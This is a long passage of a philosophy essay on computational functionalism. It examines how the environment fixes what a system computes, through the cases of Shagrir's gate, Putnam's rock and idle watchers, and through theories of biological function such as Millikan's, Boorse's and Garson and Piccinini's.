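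David Chalmers explains computation in terms of causal organisation, the pattern in which a system's parts affect one another, whatever they are made of. Formally, the state of the whole system is a list of the states of its parts, and a table gives the next state of each part. A physical system implements the table if its parts affect one another as the table specifies. This definition doesn't refer to meaning or purpose. In 1994 Chalmers accepted that one system can implement many computations, so he can say that Shagrir's gate implements AND, OR and the three-valued function, and that we don't need to choose between them.

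Harbecke and Shagrir object that scientists do choose one function over others. Marr, for example, considered several functions that would find edges and argued that the visual system computes one of them. But scientists may choose the description that best explains what interests them, which doesn't show that the others are false. Tucker makes a similar point in reply to Marcin Miłkowski, who observed that we often have to look at a mechanism's surroundings to understand it. Looking there can tell us what the mechanism does without making it do that, just as looking at people's faces tells us who is in a room without making them who they are.

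Shagrir's best objection is about when two systems perform the same computation. Suppose a factory makes a batch of sensors that all work by the same two-valued program, and we discover that a few of them distinguish a third voltage. We would still say that they all perform the same computation. We could not say this if only the most detailed structure counted. Hardly any two brains would compute the same thing either, since a single neuron with an extra level would make them different. Coelho Mollo accepts this result for gates, arguing that a three-level gate can do more than a two-level one.

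Individualists don't have to accept it. They can say that the sensors share a two-valued structure and that some also have a three-valued one, just as a wooden bar and a metal bar may share a temperature. Shagrir answers that individualists who say this concede his point, because we would then be classifying the sensors by only one of their structures. They do concede that we select a structure, but they can still deny that our selection, or the sensor's environment, gives the sensor that structure.

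Context does more than pick a label for what the device computes. In *Computation in Context*, Curtis-Trudel uses a comparison from the logician Gottlob Frege. If someone hands us a pile of playing cards and asks for the number, we need to know whether to count cards or packs, since there are fifty-two cards and one pack. We decide which to count, but the answer then depends on the pile. Similarly, we choose whether to group middle voltages with low ones, but if we do, the gate computes AND regardless of what we want. Context therefore picks out one of several real patterns, and the individualist is still right that all of them are in the device.

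The claim that there is *one* most detailed pattern is less secure. A real gate might output 7.2 volts when both inputs are at 7, and 9.8 when both are at 10. By Tucker's test, it has more than three digits. If the gate is well made, we could ignore such differences on physical grounds, because its outputs fall into three separate bands and differences within a band don't affect the next gate. A neuron that responds more smoothly may have no such bands. An individualist would then have to say how small a difference must be before it can be ignored, and may be tempted to answer by considering what the neuron is for.

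The watcher is also a problem for individualists. Suppose he would force a low output if he ever saw two middle inputs. This makes no difference on the AND grouping, where low and middle both count as 0. On the OR grouping, middle and high both count as 1, so the inputs 1, 1 would give 1 when both are high but 0 when both are middle, and the gate would no longer have a consistent two-valued table. Without ever intervening, the watcher could therefore remove one of the gate's computations and leave the other. Tucker says that a computational structure must correctly describe what a system would do and that it depends only on the system's physical structure. With the watcher present, these claims conflict. Tucker explicitly sets such cases aside by assuming that nothing masks a system's dispositions, but he then needs an account of dispositions that excludes the watcher, which brings back the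 problems with Lewis's analysis.

### Minds as computations

Suppose that to be in pain is to perform a certain computation, and that use or purpose helps determine what a system computes. A computer in pain sends its outputs to a distant machine that treats middle voltages as 0, and someone replaces that machine with one that treats them as 1. If the replacement changes what the computer computes, it could end the pain without affecting the computer at all, which Fisher's principle of mental inertia rules out. Externalists about computation therefore have a reason to deny that computation, in their sense, is enough for a mind.

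Shagrir notes that defenders of the computational theory can reply that *implementing* the right program is what matters, whether or not we would call that program the system's computation. He thinks implementation doesn't depend on meaning, so on this view replacing the distant machine would make no difference to the pain. This reply is close to Chalmers's position, but it raises the possibility that one device could implement two minds.

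Shagrir's construction doesn't show that this would happen, because it guarantees a second program with the same number of gates but not a second mind. The adder's counterpart was two OR gates, which do nothing very useful, and a mind's counterpart would probably be a jumble.

A device with four voltage levels, numbered 0 to 3, makes the possibility clearer. The levels can be grouped by whether they are at least 2 or by whether they are odd.

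| Level | At least 2? | Odd? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

Each wire now carries two independent digits. We could build every gate so that the first digit of its output depended only on the first digits of its inputs, and the second only on the second digits. The same wires and gates would run two unrelated programs at once. The odd levels are not adjacent, so this grouping is less natural than either of Shagrir's, but the gates would respond to it reliably, even for inputs they never actually received.

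If each program were enough for a mind, the device would have two minds, and one might be in pain while the other was not. A functionalist can accept this, since a laptop can run two programs at once and nobody has to decide which is the real one. But she can't use context to choose between the minds. If the mind associated with the first digit of each output were in pain, it would still be in pain when an engineer read only the second digit.

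## Choosing an environment without appeal to purpose

We still have to decide whether to count the watcher before we can say what the watched gate would do. The last proposal Pruss considers is to make that decision explicitly. We specify which environment is appropriate for a system, then work out its counterfactuals in that environment.

Pruss replies with a dilemma. If we may choose any environment we like, "just about everything is up for grabs", because a suitable choice could give almost any system almost any functional description. If one environment is objectively right for the system, he thinks we have gone back to Aristotle's idea that things have purposes, which functionalists wanted to avoid.

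He gives each half of the dilemma a single sentence. The first half is easy to support with examples, but the second is less secure, because a rule can be objective without mentioning purpose. Two such rules are "use the system's actual surroundings" and "use the surroundings that systems like this usually have." A functionalist escapes the dilemma if some rule of this kind gives acceptable answers.

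### A dial that sells drinks

*The Swapping Constraint*, by Schiller (not the Derek Shiller of the bomb example), discusses a table that the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith used for a simple vending machine. The machine sells drinks for 15 cents and takes 5-cent and 10-cent coins.

| Money in the machine | It receives 5 cents | It receives 10 cents |
|---|---|---|
| None | No output; now holds 5 | No output; now holds 10 |
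| 5 cents | No output; now holds 10 | Drink; now holds none |
| 10 cents | Drink; now holds none | Drink and 5 cents change; now holds none |

Suppose a dial has three positions, which stand for no money, 5 cents and 10 cents, and it stays wherever someone leaves it. An attendant stands beside it with a copy of the table. If a coin arrived, he would look at the dial, find the right cell in the table, turn the dial to its new position, and make it click once for a drink or twice for a drink with change. All six of the table's counterfactuals are then true of the dial, even if no coin ever arrives and the attendant never moves. The attendant can make a table true of a dial without doing anything, just as the watcher made one false of a working gate.

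With a different list, the same dial would satisfy the parity machine's table. In general, any device with enough stable states will satisfy a given table in some surroundings, if something outside could push it from any of those states to any other. The surroundings need only contain a copy of the table and a way to read and move the device.

Godfrey-Smith's example uses a bucket of water and changes only its interface with the world, the part that corresponds to the human retina. People drop coins into the bucket. Each coin puts the water into a new state, and the ripples disturb the air above it in a unique way. The interface uses a list to sort these disturbances into "nothing", "drink" and "drink with change". The list has to cover every possible sequence of coins, so it grows quickly. Three coins can arrive in 8 sequences, and ten coins in 1,024. With a long enough list, the bucket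 and its interface would respond correctly to any sequence. Godfrey-Smith claims that a change of interface could make any sufficiently complex system behave just like an intelligent agent.

Williams (2023), in *Implementation and Interpretation*, distinguishes the question of whether a physical system has a certain computational structure from the question of which computation it performs. Everyone can agree on the structure of Shagrir's gate, so the question there is which computation it performs, whereas the dial's structure is itself in question, because it is that of a vending machine in some surroundings and not in others.

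### Putnam's theorem

Putnam argued in 1988 that we don't need an attendant or a special interface, because every ordinary open system already realises every finite automaton. A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. The main version of the argument concerns automata without inputs. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out the proof for a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 as follows.

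1. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from some natural clock keep changing it.
2. Call the set of states it passes through in the first minute s1, the set for the second minute s2, and so on up to s7.
3. Suppose we want the rock to realise an automaton that alternates between A and B. Define A as "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7", and B as "s2 or s4 or s6".
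4. The rock then goes through the sequence ABABABA, as the automaton should.

Other groupings would give other automata. Shagrir points out that if the theorem were right, a human being and a rock would have the same functional organisation.

Chalmers replies that a real transition from A to B must also hold under other conditions, and that Putnam's construction fails this test in two ways. First, it fails for the transitions that actually happen, because a small change in the weather at 12:03 could have sent the rock into a state outside B. Putnam had argued that the rock's state determines what it does next, given the conditions at its boundary from then on. Chalmers objects that we may not fix the conditions during the next minute, since that rules out any outside disturbance. Second, the construction fails for transitions that never happen, because nothing in the rock corresponds to states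 in the automaton's rules that don't come up on this run.

Chalmers then shows that a rock would pass both tests if it contained a clock, which goes reliably through a series of states, and a dial, which stays at whatever setting it has. We can match the clock's states at the dial's actual setting to the sequence of states the automaton actually goes through. We can then use the other dial settings for the automaton states that don't come up. All the counterfactuals are then true. He concludes that automata without inputs are too simple to describe a mind. His own account, which describes a system by the states of its parts, also requires each part to occupy its own region of the physical system.

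In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) defends a weaker claim than Putnam's. He argues that over a limited period, every open system goes through an automaton's *trace*, the series of states the automaton passes through on one particular run. Chalmers can accept this, since he says Putnam's construction gives only a trace. Bishop and Chalmers disagree about whether a trace is enough, which is the old disagreement about whether machinery that does nothing can matter to experience.

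Chalmers's requirement is a good answer to Putnam, but it doesn't exclude the dial with its attendant. Putnam grouped the rock's states strangely and left its surroundings alone, whereas the dial has three natural states but strange surroundings. In those surroundings, the transitions hold for every state and every coin. To exclude the dial, we would have to require that the transitions also hold without the attendant, and then say which other changes in the surroundings a system must withstand.

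Chalmers requires the transition to occur however the system came to be in its state, and adds in a parenthesis, "perhaps with some restriction ruling out extraordinary environmental circumstances; perhaps not". Without a restriction, hardly anything would realise an automaton. An AND gate fails without power, and even a clock, his example of a system that runs whatever its environment, would stop in a furnace. So he needs the restriction, and he has to define "extraordinary". He could leave the word vague when arguing against Putnam, because ordinary changes in the environment would disrupt the transitions of Putnam's rock.

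### Leaving the surroundings as they are

On the most literal reading of a counterfactual, the watcher's plans are part of the actual surroundings. We could instead hold everything outside the system in its actual state and ask what the system would do if only its own states and inputs were different. Researchers in causal modelling often use this method to separate the effects of one variable from those of others.

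Integrated information theory applies the idea to consciousness. It holds that how conscious a system is depends on how far its parts together constrain its own past and future states. Shiller counts it as an unusual form of functionalism, because it describes how parts affect one another without mentioning memory, belief or any other cognitive role. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) treats the units outside a system as background conditions and fixes them in their current state, which makes them causally inert. *Integrated information in the thermodynamic limit* (2018) describes the same treatment in an earlier version of the theory.

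In a small example, three units, A, B and E, are each either on or off. A comes on if B or E is on. The system consists of A and B, and E is outside it.

| State of B | A's next state if E stays off | A's next state if E stays on |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | On |
| On | On | On |

With E off, A copies B. With E on, A is on whatever B does.

Suppose E is an idle watcher. B is on and E is off, but E would come on immediately if B went off. A would then be on whether or not B was, so by the simple counterfactual test A doesn't copy B. If we instead keep E off, as it actually is, and imagine B going off, A goes off too. This gives us the first column, which describes how A and B work when nobody interferes. The same procedure deals with the man watching the gate, since we fix him sitting still. It also keeps the gate's power supply, which total isolation removed.

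In the theory's current procedure, described in *Intrinsic cause-effect power*, Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2025) still use the background's present state to work out what a system would do next. But to work out what could have led to the system's present state, they average over the states the background might have been in one step earlier.

Suppose A is on now and E is off, and that B and E each turn on or off at random at every step. Three of the four possible earlier combinations of B and E would have turned A on, and E is on in two of those three. If all four were equally likely beforehand, the chance that E was on is two in three. The calculation therefore gives A a two-in-three chance of being on now even if B had been off, whereas fixing E at off would give zero. So an outside unit that is idle now can affect the result if it might have acted a moment ago. This doesn't matter to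 a functionalist who only wants to fill in a machine table, because the table lists what follows each state, not what led to it.

A more serious problem is that some things can interfere without changing. Suppose an AND gate is a relay in which two magnets pull on an arm, and the arm moves to output a 1 only if both magnets are on. One input is always 1 and the other is always 0, so the arm never moves. Somebody puts a peg through a hole in the casing, so that it sits in the arm's path without touching the arm. If we keep the peg fixed and imagine that both inputs are 1, the arm hits the peg and the output stays at 0. Like the watcher, the peg does nothing, and it seems just as irrelevant to whether the relay is an AND gate, but fixing the surroundings doesn't exclude it.

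A functionalist could try fixing the force the peg exerts instead of its position. The peg actually exerts none, so the arm would then move freely and the gate would output 1. But for the floor in Shiller's example, we have to fix the position and let the force vary. Similarly, we have to fix the voltage of the gate's power supply and let the gate draw as much current as it needs.

She could combine the two by fixing the position or voltage of whatever is acting on the system and leaving out everything else. This rule doesn't mention purpose, and it gives the right answers for the floor, the power supply, the peg, the watcher and the bomb. It is probably the best rule based on the actual surroundings. But if the peg rests lightly against the arm, it is acting on the arm and we have to include it, so whether the relay is an AND gate would depend on contact too faint to affect anything.

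The rule also holds too much fixed. When part of the brain becomes more active, its blood vessels widen, but if we hold them at their present width, the extra blood doesn't arrive. Between pulses on Fisher's Pulse World, no pulse is acting on Paula's brain, so the rule leaves out the pulses her thinking depends on.

### The usual environment

Pulses are a regular part of Pulse World, while idle watchers are rare on Earth. This suggests we should work out a system's counterfactuals in the surroundings usual for systems of its type.

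Koons and Pruss object that this is circular. A functionalist identifies a system's type by its functional roles. If those roles depend on what systems of the same type usually do, or on where they usually live, she has to know the type before she can describe the roles. One way out is to treat "type" as another variable in the long sentence that defines mental states, which then requires only that there be *some* type whose members usually behave in the required way. Koons and Pruss reply that this fails for a mind that is the only one of its type.

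It also makes the requirement too easy to meet or too easy to fail, because everything belongs to many types. If any type will do, we can choose "dials with attendants" and count the dial as a vending machine again. If every type matters, the woman wearing the bomb has no mind, because she belongs to the type "human beings wearing a bomb" as well as "human beings", and people of the first type usually have a bomb nearby.

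A functionalist could avoid the circle by identifying types physically, for example by counting all the gates from one production line as one type. We can then find out what usually surrounds such gates without knowing what they compute. This works well enough for gates and human brains, but it has odd consequences when surroundings change. Suppose a manufacturer has sold a thousand identical gates, and idle watchers sit beside 499 of them. The usual surroundings contain no watcher, so all thousand are AND gates, including the watched ones. If two more gates get watchers, the usual surroundings contain a watcher, and all thousand stop being AND gates, including the 499 with nobody near them. For minds, this would be even harder to believe than the original result, in which a watcher affected only a system he sat near.

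Christopher Boorse's 1977 account of health is the best-known attempt to define normal functioning statistically. On his account, a part of an organism functions normally if it makes the contribution to survival and reproduction that is typical for the organism's reference class, which is an age group of one sex of a species. Boorse doesn't appeal to design or evolutionary history, though he treats survival and reproduction as goals that organisms have. A functionalist could use an account like his to determine which transitions in a brain are normal, and perhaps which surroundings are.

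Elselijn Kingma objected in 2007 that statistics don't determine which reference classes to use. A heavy drinker's liver is damaged compared with those of other people his age, but typical compared with those of other heavy drinkers. Rejecting heavy drinkers as a reference class because drinking damages the liver would be circular, since "damage" is one of the notions the account was supposed to explain. The bomb wearer raises the same difficulty about types of system.

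In 2010, Kingma raised a second problem, which concerns surroundings more directly. What a healthy organ does depends on its situation. A stomach digesting a meal behaves differently from an empty one, and both may be healthy. So a statistical account has to define normal function by what is typical in the organ's situation. But the liver typically fails after a large overdose of paracetamol, so the account implies that a failing liver is functioning normally in that situation. Excluding overdoses because they are harmful would assume that we already know how a liver should work.

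Excluding rare environments would not reliably exclude harmful ones, since some rare situations are harmless, such as a first night in a tent, and some common ones are harmful, such as breathing polluted city air. If most people spent their lives in air that made their brains work badly, a functionalist who excluded only rare environments would have to describe their minds by what happens in that air. She might accept this, since those people would still think and feel, though less clearly. Describing a system by what usually happens is harder to accept for one of Koons and Pruss's other examples, an injured visual system that rarely or never responds as it should but is still a system for recognising shapes.

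A person with no physical relatives has no usual environment except her own. For the woman who formed by chance in a room of air, the functionalist could use the surroundings she has had for most of her life. If a watcher formed with her and has sat in the room ever since, those surroundings include him.

### Counting over many situations

David Manley and Ryan Wasserman proposed in 2008 that a thing has a disposition if it would give the response in a suitable proportion of the situations in which the trigger occurs. A glass counts as fragile because it would break in enough of the situations where something strikes it, even though it wouldn't break if it were wrapped in foam. Chalmers suggests something similar when he says that a system must make the right transition in all situations, "or perhaps most".

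This is an attractive answer to the idle watcher. We consider many situations in which the gate receives two 1s, and the watcher appears in only some of them. Because we don't treat the actual situation as special, the gate in the drawer and its working duplicate get the same result, as they should if being an AND gate is intrinsic. The result also doesn't depend on how many other gates have watchers.

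But there are infinitely many possible situations, so we can't just count them. We have to weight them, and the answer depends on the weights. The invented figures below show three ways of weighting the situations in which a gate receives two 1s, in per cent.

| Situation | Output | Equal weights | Weights from everyday use | Weights favouring the actual case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power on, nobody interferes | 1 | 25 | 90 | 5 |
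| Power on, watcher interferes | 0 | 25 | 1 | 90 |
| Power off, no watcher | None | 25 | 9 | 4 |
| Power off, watcher present | None | 25 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total for output 1** | | **25** | **90** | **5** |

If the gate has to output 1 in more than half the situations, it counts as an AND gate only when the situations are weighted by everyday use. Those weights depend either on what people use gates for, which brings in purpose, or on where gates usually are, which brings back the problems with the usual environment.

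Equal weights still depend on a choice of what to measure. Suppose a component works as an AND gate if its supply is between 6 and 12 volts, and we consider supplies from 0 to 12 volts. If we give equal ranges of voltage equal weight, the component works in half the cases. We could instead give equal weight to equal ranges of the power that each supply would deliver to a fixed resistance. Power increases with the square of the voltage, so the component works in (144 − 36)/144 of the cases, or three quarters. If the rule requires 60 per cent, the component counts as an AND gate when we weight by power but not when we weight by voltage.

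The result is worse for a human brain. Nearly all of the universe is close to a vacuum, so if we weight possible locations by volume, a brain would respond normally in almost none of them. We could count only places with air, warmth and a supply of blood, but then we would be choosing the appropriate environment. Manley and Wasserman can leave the range and the proportion partly to context because they are explaining what speakers mean by words like "fragile", but a functionalist can't let speakers decide whether someone has a mind.

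She might avoid weights by choosing the surroundings in which a system makes the most distinctions between its inputs. An unpowered gate makes none, and neither does one whose watcher would always force a 0. A powered gate that nobody interferes with distinguishes two 1s from the other input pairs. This picks out the AND gate's table without mentioning purpose or frequency. But the dial makes the most distinctions when it has an attendant with a very long list, so she would also have to exclude surroundings in which something other than the system makes the distinctions.

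### Surroundings that do the work themselves

In one of Shiller's examples, nearly all the work happens outside the supposed mind. A wall holds a frozen human brain for every state a brain can be in, and an arrow points at one of them. A computer searches the wall for a brain in the state that a living version of the current brain would have entered after receiving the incoming signals, and moves the arrow to it. No brain on the wall ever does anything, but "the brain the arrow is pointing at" goes through all the right states, and would have done so for other signals too.

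After reviewing proposals for excluding such systems, Shiller concludes that the parts that play the functional roles need some kind of integrity. One natural interpretation is that what happens to a part must result from causal powers inside the system. The frozen brains fail this requirement, and so does the dial, because the attendant's list determines where the dial goes next.

Other philosophers have suggested similar restrictions on how we match physical states with computational ones. Mallah, in *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations*, gives the example of a weighing scale with five weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 units, whose pointer can show any total from 0 to 31. If we write "prime" beside 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, the pointer gives the right answer for all 32 combinations of weights. But the scale only adds, and the person who wrote the labels had to work out which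 numbers are prime. Mallah therefore bars matchings in which the labels supply the answer. Roughly, a part's physical state must not reveal more about the earlier states that produced it than its computational value does. The pointer breaks this rule because its exact position reveals which weights are on the scale.

Schiller's constraint excludes the bucket. It counts two physical states as the same computational state only if swapping them would not disrupt the system's behavior. Suppose someone puts in four 5-cent coins, and the first three buy a drink. The water's state after the first coin differs from its state after the fourth, but both are supposed to mean "holds 5 cents". If we swapped them, the next coin would produce ripples that the interface would misread unless someone rewrote its list. The constraint does not exclude the dial, because the dial's second position is the same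 whenever it occurs, and the attendant would treat it the same way.

To exclude the attendant, a functionalist could require the surroundings to stay the same regardless of the system's state or input. The attendant breaks this rule because he would turn the dial differently for different coins. So does the watcher, who would act on some inputs and not on others. A steady voltage, a steady temperature and the regular pulses of Pulse World all satisfy the rule.

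This rule leaves much less undetermined. In Fisher's example, the neuron fires at 2 units of stimulation, and each of its two active dendrites supplies 1. Suppose the surroundings can add or remove any constant amount of stimulation.

| Constant amount from outside | When the neuron fires | Table |
|---|---|---|
| −1 or less | Never | Always 0 |
| 0 | Both dendrites active | AND |
| 1 | At least one active | OR |
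| 2 or more | Always | Always 1 |

Steady surroundings of this kind can produce only four of the sixteen possible tables for two inputs. For example, no constant amount makes the neuron fire only when exactly one dendrite is active, because activating the second dendrite can only increase the total. So Pruss's claim that nearly everything is up for grabs is true if any environment can be chosen, but not if the environment must be steady, because the neuron itself then rules out most of the tables.

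The requirement is too strict for living things, however, because a brain's blood supply has to change with its activity. A functionalist could let the surroundings vary as long as they only keep conditions inside the system steady. But the scripted manipulator would also keep the series of states in his script steady. To exclude him, the functionalist would have to say that oxygen level counts as a condition and a brain state does not, although a brain's oxygen level is one of its physical states.

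Shiller infers that present computer architectures are unsuitable for building *unambiguously* conscious systems. He attributes this to particular technical choices and doesn't conclude that artificial consciousness is impossible. The dial helps to show why someone might worry about these architectures. In an ordinary computer, the memory cell that stores a simulated neuron's state doesn't change by itself. A processor reads it, works out the new value and writes that value back, much as the attendant turns the dial. If the memory is the whole system, something outside the system changes it. If the system includes the processor, the change comes from inside, but one processor may be serving thousands of simulated neurons in turn, and it is then unclear whether each neuron has the integrity Shiller asks for.

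Excluding environments that do the system's work for it also leaves open which of the remaining environments to use. Fisher's neuron has one table if the outside amount is 0 and another if it is 1, and both amounts are steady. The functionalist could use whatever amount is actually arriving. For a neuron in Edna's head, this gives AND, which is the table her brain relies on. Between pulses, it also gives AND for the matching neuron in Paula's head, but Paula can drive her car only because the pulses make that neuron work as an OR gate.

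## Choosing an environment by appeal to purpose

One could say that Paula's neuron is *supposed* to receive pulses and that Edna's is not, because only Paula's ancestors lived among them. The appropriate environment for a system would then be the one in which it is supposed to work. Pruss thinks functionalists can't say this without going back to Aristotle. But philosophers have also explained what a thing is supposed to do by its evolutionary history, by what it contributes to survival or to an organism's upkeep, and by what people intend. The table shows which environment would be appropriate on each account for a human brain, a new structure in a mutant's brain, and something people have built.

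| What purpose depends on | Human brain | New structure in a mutant | Built device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection history | Conditions in which brains helped our ancestors survive | None, because the structure has no history | Conditions its makers had in mind |
| Present contribution to survival | A healthy body in a natural human habitat | The same, if the structure would help the mutant survive there | Conditions in which people would choose the device for its effects |
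| Self-maintenance | Surroundings in which the body keeps itself going | The same | Left open |
| Makers' and users' intentions | None, unless somebody designed it | None | Conditions its makers or users intend |
| The thing's own nature | Conditions for exercising human powers | Depends on the mutant's nature | None, if built things have no natures |

### Selection history

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. On the most widely held account, its function is to pump, because pumping helped our ancestors survive and pass on the genes for hearts. Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) calls this the heart's "proper function", and Neander defines function in a similar way. A heart too diseased to pump still has this function, because its ancestry is the same. The account therefore allows for malfunction, which is difficult for an account based only on what a part can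 do now.

Millikan argues that we need history even to say what an animal is disposed to do. A mouse called Amos is disposed to run from cats, but not under water, without oxygen or just after eating cyanide. So he is disposed to run from cats in normal conditions, but "normal" can't mean conditions in which he works properly, because that would be circular. It can't mean the conditions most mice are in either. If someone threw every mouse except Amos into outer space, space would count as normal, and his main disposition in normal conditions would be to explode. It also can't mean the conditions in which he would be most likely to survive, because those include a world without cats and a drug in his water that stops ageing. Millikan concludes that normal conditions are, roughly, those mice were living in when their dispositions helped them survive.

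For a human brain, these conditions include air, a living body and a blood supply that varies with the brain's activity. Normal conditions don't have to be common. Even if a mating display usually fails to attract a mate, its normal conditions are still those in which it has succeeded. Defining normality this way avoids the main difficulty with defining it statistically.

Even if an idle watcher had sat beside each of our ancestors, it would not belong to the normal conditions. A functionalist can count only the conditions that help explain how brains helped our ancestors survive, and the watchers don't help explain this because they never acted. They would be included only if the normal conditions were read literally, as all the conditions in which brains helped our ancestors survive.

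History is less helpful with things that no ancestor did. Natural selection can't have favoured a particular response to traffic lights, because traffic lights are too recent. Millikan deals with such cases through *derived* proper functions. If a mechanism has the function of producing states that suit new circumstances, as learning does, those states get functions from the mechanism. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, defends this idea against Justin Garson's objection that the traditional theory cannot give functions to traits that first appear during an individual's life. In *Functions and Populations* (2024), Garson offers a more general theory, on which an activity can also gain a function by helping something persist longer than its competitors. A connection between two neurons might gain a function in this way during a single lifetime.

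### Natural habitats

Suppose a world exactly like ours came into existence by chance five minutes ago. Nothing in it has an evolutionary history, so on Millikan's account no heart in it has the function of pumping. Bigelow and Pargetter (1987), in *Functions*, find this hard to accept. They propose that a part has a function when it gives a creature a propensity that improves its chances of survival in its natural habitat. The hearts in the five-minute-old world meet this condition, as does the sting of a bee that never uses it. Mitchell, in *Function, Fitness and Disposition*, objects that this theory does not address the explanatory problem that philosophers developed historical accounts to solve. This objection matters less to a functionalist who only needs to choose an environment.

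Bigelow and Pargetter extend the idea of a habitat to organs. An organ's natural habitat is a healthy, functioning system of the other organs usual for the species. A brain's habitat is therefore a healthy human body, which excludes a pump that would stall if the visual cortex became too active. They admit that "natural habitat" is vague. After a sudden change, the old surroundings still count as natural for a while, until at some unclear point the new ones do instead.

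In *Proper environment and the SEP account of biological function*, Bertrand (2011) endorses Alvin Plantinga's objection that the SEP account defines functions by habitats and habitats by functions, since a healthy body is one whose organs perform their functions properly. Koons and Pruss argue similarly.

1. A theory like this must measure the propensity to survive and reproduce either in the species' normal environment or in the organism's actual one.
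2. An environment is normal for a species only if its members are disposed to reproduce in it. The first option is therefore circular.
3. On the second option, our traits have functions only if our actual environment is one in which they help us survive. We could then tell that our environment was still normal just by noticing that we were thinking.
4. Nobody can find out about her environment like that.

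The second option is wrong, because someone in a falling aircraft can think clearly even if no thought could improve her chances. Step 2 is easier to resist, because a biologist can identify a species' habitat by finding out where it has long lived, although this method appeals to history. In *There Are No Ahistorical Theories of Function*, Garson argues that history is implicit in the idea of a natural habitat, and that other supposedly ahistorical theories also rely on history.

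Bertrand agrees that a habitat can't just be wherever an organism is now. Otherwise a liver's functions might change while a surgeon carried it from a donor to a recipient. Similarly, a miner trapped with little air may survive because her heart and lungs are working too weakly to use much oxygen. Bertrand says this is a lucky malfunction.

To exclude such cases, Adrian Bardon required that the circumstances have been common enough to affect the genes of the whole species. Bertrand thinks this is too strict, because the closely spaced stripes of Sumatran tigers camouflage them in dense jungle, where other tigers don't live. But if we count smaller groups, the requirement becomes too lax. Bertrand imagines seven houseflies with holes in their air sacs, five of which survive because a second mutation makes them breathe slowly. The circumstances have affected the genes of this tiny population,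 yet the slow breathing still seems to be a lucky malfunction.

Bertrand proposes that a part has a function if it improves the chances of survival in circumstances where the population persists, or will persist, for an evolutionarily significant time. This is roughly long enough for a useless trait to start deteriorating through mutation. The miner's cave doesn't qualify, and the definition doesn't mention health. But Bertrand accepts that whether a part has a function now may depend on what happens later. This is odd for stripes, but much odder for minds, because if an asteroid wiped out a new kind of animal after ten years, its brain structures might never have had functions. A functionalist who relied on those functions would then have to say that no such animal had ever been in pain.

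### Self-maintenance

Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, look at how an organism keeps itself in existence now. Like Bickhard, they discuss the candle flame, which helps to keep itself burning. They call this circular dependence "closure", and they say that a part has a function when it meets three conditions:

1. the part contributes to maintaining the system's organisation;
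2. the system helps to produce and maintain the part; and
3. the system produces several distinct structures that contribute in different ways.

A heart meets all three. A flame's components have no functions, because together they maintain only one pattern, the flame itself.

Oxygen, food and gravity help to maintain an organism, but the organism doesn't produce them, so Mossio and colleagues call them useful rather than functional. This distinction gives a functionalist the rule she needed for isolating systems selectively, which is to keep whatever is useful to the organism and leave out everything else, including the watcher. A faulty ventilator is useful but also likely to interfere, so she can keep the air it supplies and leave out the fault. The rule also works for a woman who forms by chance in a room of air, because her body begins to maintain itself at once.

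However, on this account we can say what is useful only once we have chosen an environment. Mossio and colleagues say that a system maintains itself relative to given surroundings, and that its functions depend on them too. For a living person, we can usually choose her actual surroundings, since they are keeping her alive. Dysfunction is harder to account for. Someone whose eyes fail can survive by maintaining herself in a different way, so to call her eyes dysfunctional, Mossio and colleagues have to compare her with a class of similar organisms. This again raises the question of which class to use.

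Nurses might keep a patient alive whatever she thought. Her daydreams may then contribute nothing to maintaining her body, but they are still daydreams. A functionalist can allow for this by using self-maintenance only to identify the brain's supplies, and then asking what the brain would do with them, whether or not the result helped the body survive. The functionalist can thus use an account of purpose to choose the environment without also using it to decide which roles count as mental, and this is enough to answer Pruss's question about environments.

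### Appropriate situations

Organs also need to work at the right times. Garson and Piccinini address this with a three-part theory in *Functions Must Be Performed at Appropriate Rates in Appropriate Situations*. *Functions and their Appropriate Rate of Performance* (2011) presents that paper as a reply to Kingma's criticism of Boorse.

- A function is a non-negligible contribution to survival or to inclusive fitness, which takes account of the reproduction of relatives as well as one's own.
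- The appropriate situations for a function are typical situations in which the trait makes such a contribution.
- An appropriate rate is one that makes an adequate contribution in those situations.

Under this theory, a liver failing after a paracetamol overdose doesn't have to count as working normally, because it isn't making its usual contribution. The theory also provides a better reason than rarity for excluding hostile watchers, because a brain that a watcher has taken over no longer helps its owner survive, even if such watchers are common.

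Helpful watchers are harder to exclude. Suppose nearly everyone had a watcher who would correct any dangerous mistake before it did harm. Situations with a watcher would then be typical, and people's brains would still contribute to their survival. We would have to describe each brain as if it could not make those mistakes, although only the watcher would prevent them. Millikan's account avoids this problem because our ancestors had no watchers.

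In *Teleological Functions* (2021), Piccinini himself describes a problem he later found with the theory. It gave no way to distinguish healthy reasons for a function to stop from pathological ones, and so sometimes no way to determine whether an organ was working at the right rate. For example, a stomach that contains food may not digest it because its owner is exercising hard or because she is ill. The same problem arises for brains. A sleeper and someone who has taken an overdose of a sedative may both fail to respond to a quiet voice, but a description of how the brain should work has to include sleep and leave out the overdose.

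### Makers' and users' intentions

The simplest way to choose a logic gate's appropriate environment seems to be to appeal to its makers' intentions. They intend it to run at a certain voltage, so that is its appropriate environment. Koons and Pruss argue that intentions can't determine the appropriate environment for a mind.

1. Suppose a thing has a mind only if it has parts that are supposed to play certain roles, and that a part is supposed to play a role only if a maker or user intends it to.
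2. Then everything with a mind must be something that somebody made or uses.
3. Makers and users have intentions, so they have minds.
4. Somebody must therefore have made or used them too, and so on without end. Each purpose depends on an earlier one, so none of them ever gets any content.

The same regress arises if purposes come from a community's shared rules, because members need beliefs and intentions to follow rules. Koons and Pruss add that sharks are solitary but surely have mental states.

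This is a good argument against making intentions the only source of purpose, but it doesn't affect an account on which natural selection supplies the first purposes. On that account, the regress stops with animals that nobody made. Millikan holds that human intentions have proper functions of their own, and that the things we make get their functions from those intentions. So a can opener of an entirely new design is still a can opener, even if it has never opened a can.

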